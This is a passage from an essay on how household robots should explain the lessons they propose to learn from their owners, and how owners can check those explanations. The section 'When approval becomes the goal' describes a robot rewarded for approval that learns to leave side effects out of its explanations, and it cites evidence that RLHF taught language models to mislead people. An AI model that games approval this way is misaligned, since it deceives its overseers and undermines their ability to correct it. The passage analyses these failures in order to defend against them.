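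All participants watched demonstrations of the robots' best paths and then practised on new maps. One group predicted the path, a second predicted it and explained their prediction, and a third saw a wrong path, explained the mistake and corrected it. The wrong paths were based on common errors from an earlier study, such as cutting through mud when a detour would have been better. All participants took a test straight away, and 30 took a second test 1 to 1.5 days later.

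The results supported none of the study's six hypotheses. The teaching method did not significantly affect people's predictions on either test. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between tests while the other group declined, and the thesis treats this as a sign of better retention, but the difference was not significant and each group had only 8 to 12 people on the second test. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

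The difficulty of the robot's policy had a clearer effect. People predicted the taxi much better than the skateboarder, whose costs were more finely balanced. In the groups that wrote explanations, people who reasoned about costs and rewards generally did better than those who copied earlier demonstrations. This evidence is also weak, because only two people mainly copied. But it suggests that an owner would benefit from seeing what the robot does and also learning what it is trading off, such as a tidy kitchen against the risk of removing someone's drink.

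### Believing an explanation too easily

People may also trust a machine more because it gives an explanation, whether or not the explanation is good. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with the help of an AI system. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong. People and the system together performed no better with explanations than when people were shown only the system's confidence.

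An owner would then approve more good lessons and more bad ones, so a manufacturer can't show that its explanations work by showing that they lead owners to approve more lessons.

One remedy is to make people think before they see the answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had some people decide for themselves first, others wait for the system's suggestion, and others request it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing explanations alone, but people liked the most effective ones least. A robot could ask, "What do you think I should learn from last night?" before proposing a lesson. An owner who answered "nothing, the cup was just in the way" would be less likely to accept a general rule about cups. Few owners would put up with being asked before every lesson, though.

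### When approval becomes the goal

So far the explanations have been misleading by accident. If a robot's training rewards it for getting lessons approved, it may come to mislead its owner systematically. The argument goes like this:

1. The robot proposes lessons with explanations, and training rewards whatever leads to approval.
2. Approval can rise because the lessons get better or because the explanations get more appealing.
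3. For a lesson that the owner would refuse if they understood it, an explanation that hides the problem earns more reward than an honest one.
4. Training therefore strengthens whatever produces such explanations, even if nobody intended this and the robot has no idea of deceiving anyone.

Suppose a robot is rewarded for each lesson its owner approves, and it proposes 80 good lessons and 20 bad ones. With honest explanations, the owner approves 95% of the good lessons and 20% of the bad ones, or 76 + 4 = 80. If the explanations leave out the lessons' side effects, the owner approves 95% of both, or 76 + 19 = 95. The robot's reward rises by nearly a fifth, though its lessons are no better. Bad lessons now make up 20% of those the owner approves, up from 5%.

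Experiments provide evidence for something like this in language models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with rewards based on human approval. The models got no better at answering questions about long texts or solving programming problems, but they got better at convincing people with limited time that their answers were right. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the programs.

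The argument applies only if approval affects what the robot learns about explaining. An engineer can prevent this by never training the component that writes explanations on the owner's decisions to accept or reject lessons. But a manufacturer creates the same pressure, without training on any single decision, if it compares several versions of a robot and keeps the one whose lessons owners approve most often.

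Owners may also notice a bad lesson later and become more suspicious. Training on their complaints would penalise misleading explanations, but it works poorly for faults that owners never notice or don't connect with the lesson.

### Checking a persuasive account

The best protection is to reward explanations for something other than approval. For instance, a person who has read only the explanation could predict what the updated copy of the robot will do in several situations, and a program could compare the predictions with the copy's behaviour. The explanation would be rewarded if it made these predictions more accurate than predictions made without it.

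The cup robot shows why the comparison is necessary. After its two lessons, the explanation "you want empty cups cleared" sounded reasonable and matched its behaviour in five of the eight situations, but someone who expected the robot never to clear anything would have been right in seven.

The robot must not choose the situations. If it picked the one empty cup that it clears and the four full cups, the same explanation would score five out of five. A random selection is fairer, although it can miss rare faults.

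Another program could therefore search for counterexamples, situations in which the explanation and the copy's behaviour disagree. For the cup robot, it would soon find a case where the robot leaves an empty cup alone after eight. Such a case is hard to explain away, because the owner can see the cup and the robot's response without judging any prose. Looking back on MYCIN in 1993, Clancey wished the project had taught students in a similar way, by challenging them to find patients on whom the program failed and explain why.

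However, an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that an explanation is right, because the program may have looked in the wrong places. The robot could also produce an explanation so vague that nothing contradicts it, such as "I will be more considerate about cups". The prediction test would catch this, because a vague explanation wouldn't help anyone predict anything.

If a bad lesson gets through, the owner should be able to undo it. This makes approval less risky and the effects of persuasion less lasting. But restoring last Monday's weights also removes everything the robot has learned since. An engineer could retrain it on the later lessons without the bad one, but the result may differ in other ways, as it did when the cup robot's two lessons came in a different order. Undoing a lesson also doesn't bring back a letter the robot has thrown away. For actions like that, the owner needs to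 see the counterexamples before approving the lesson, or the robot should keep the letter in a box for a month before throwing it away.

### Many small approvals

All these checks take the owner's time. If a robot proposes ten small lessons a day about things like cups, cushions and socks, its owner has to make 3,650 decisions a year. At thirty seconds each, that is about 30 hours. Most of the lessons will be harmless, and an owner who has approved two hundred in a row has little reason to read the next one closely.

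Programmers who work with AI agents already have this problem. In a 2025 post on its programming agent Claude Code, Anthropic described "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention. Anthropic responded by letting the agent work freely within limits on which files and network connections it could reach. In the company's own use, this cut permission requests by 84%.

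A household robot could have similar limits. The owner might let it learn where to put plastic cups and clean towels without asking, but always require approval for lessons about medicine, documents, guests or anything breakable. A program should decide which lessons need approval by comparing what the robot does with and without each lesson, not by relying on the robot's description. Otherwise a lesson described as being about towels could also change, without the owner's approval, what the robot does with medicine.

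Combining lessons into a weekly summary would give owners fewer decisions to make, but it could hide one bad lesson among thirty good ones. Owners might then approve the whole summary because most of it looks fine. Letting them refuse single lessons and listing those with the most serious consequences first would help.

Small lessons can also add up to a change the owner would have refused. Suppose a robot starts by clearing only empty cups, and each new lesson lets it clear cups that are one percentage point fuller. After thirty approvals, it clears cups that are up to 30% full, though each step looked trivial compared with the one before. The robot should therefore also compare its proposed behaviour with a fixed earlier version: "In March I cleared only empty cups. With this change, I would clear cups that are up to 30% full."

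A manufacturer could measure whether owners are still paying attention by occasionally including, among the robot's proposals, a deliberately bad lesson that the robot will never adopt. Airport security systems similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If an owner approves six of ten such lessons, their approval of the real ones provides little protection. The robot should then propose fewer lessons, or leave more of its behaviour unchanged until the owner has time to review the changes.
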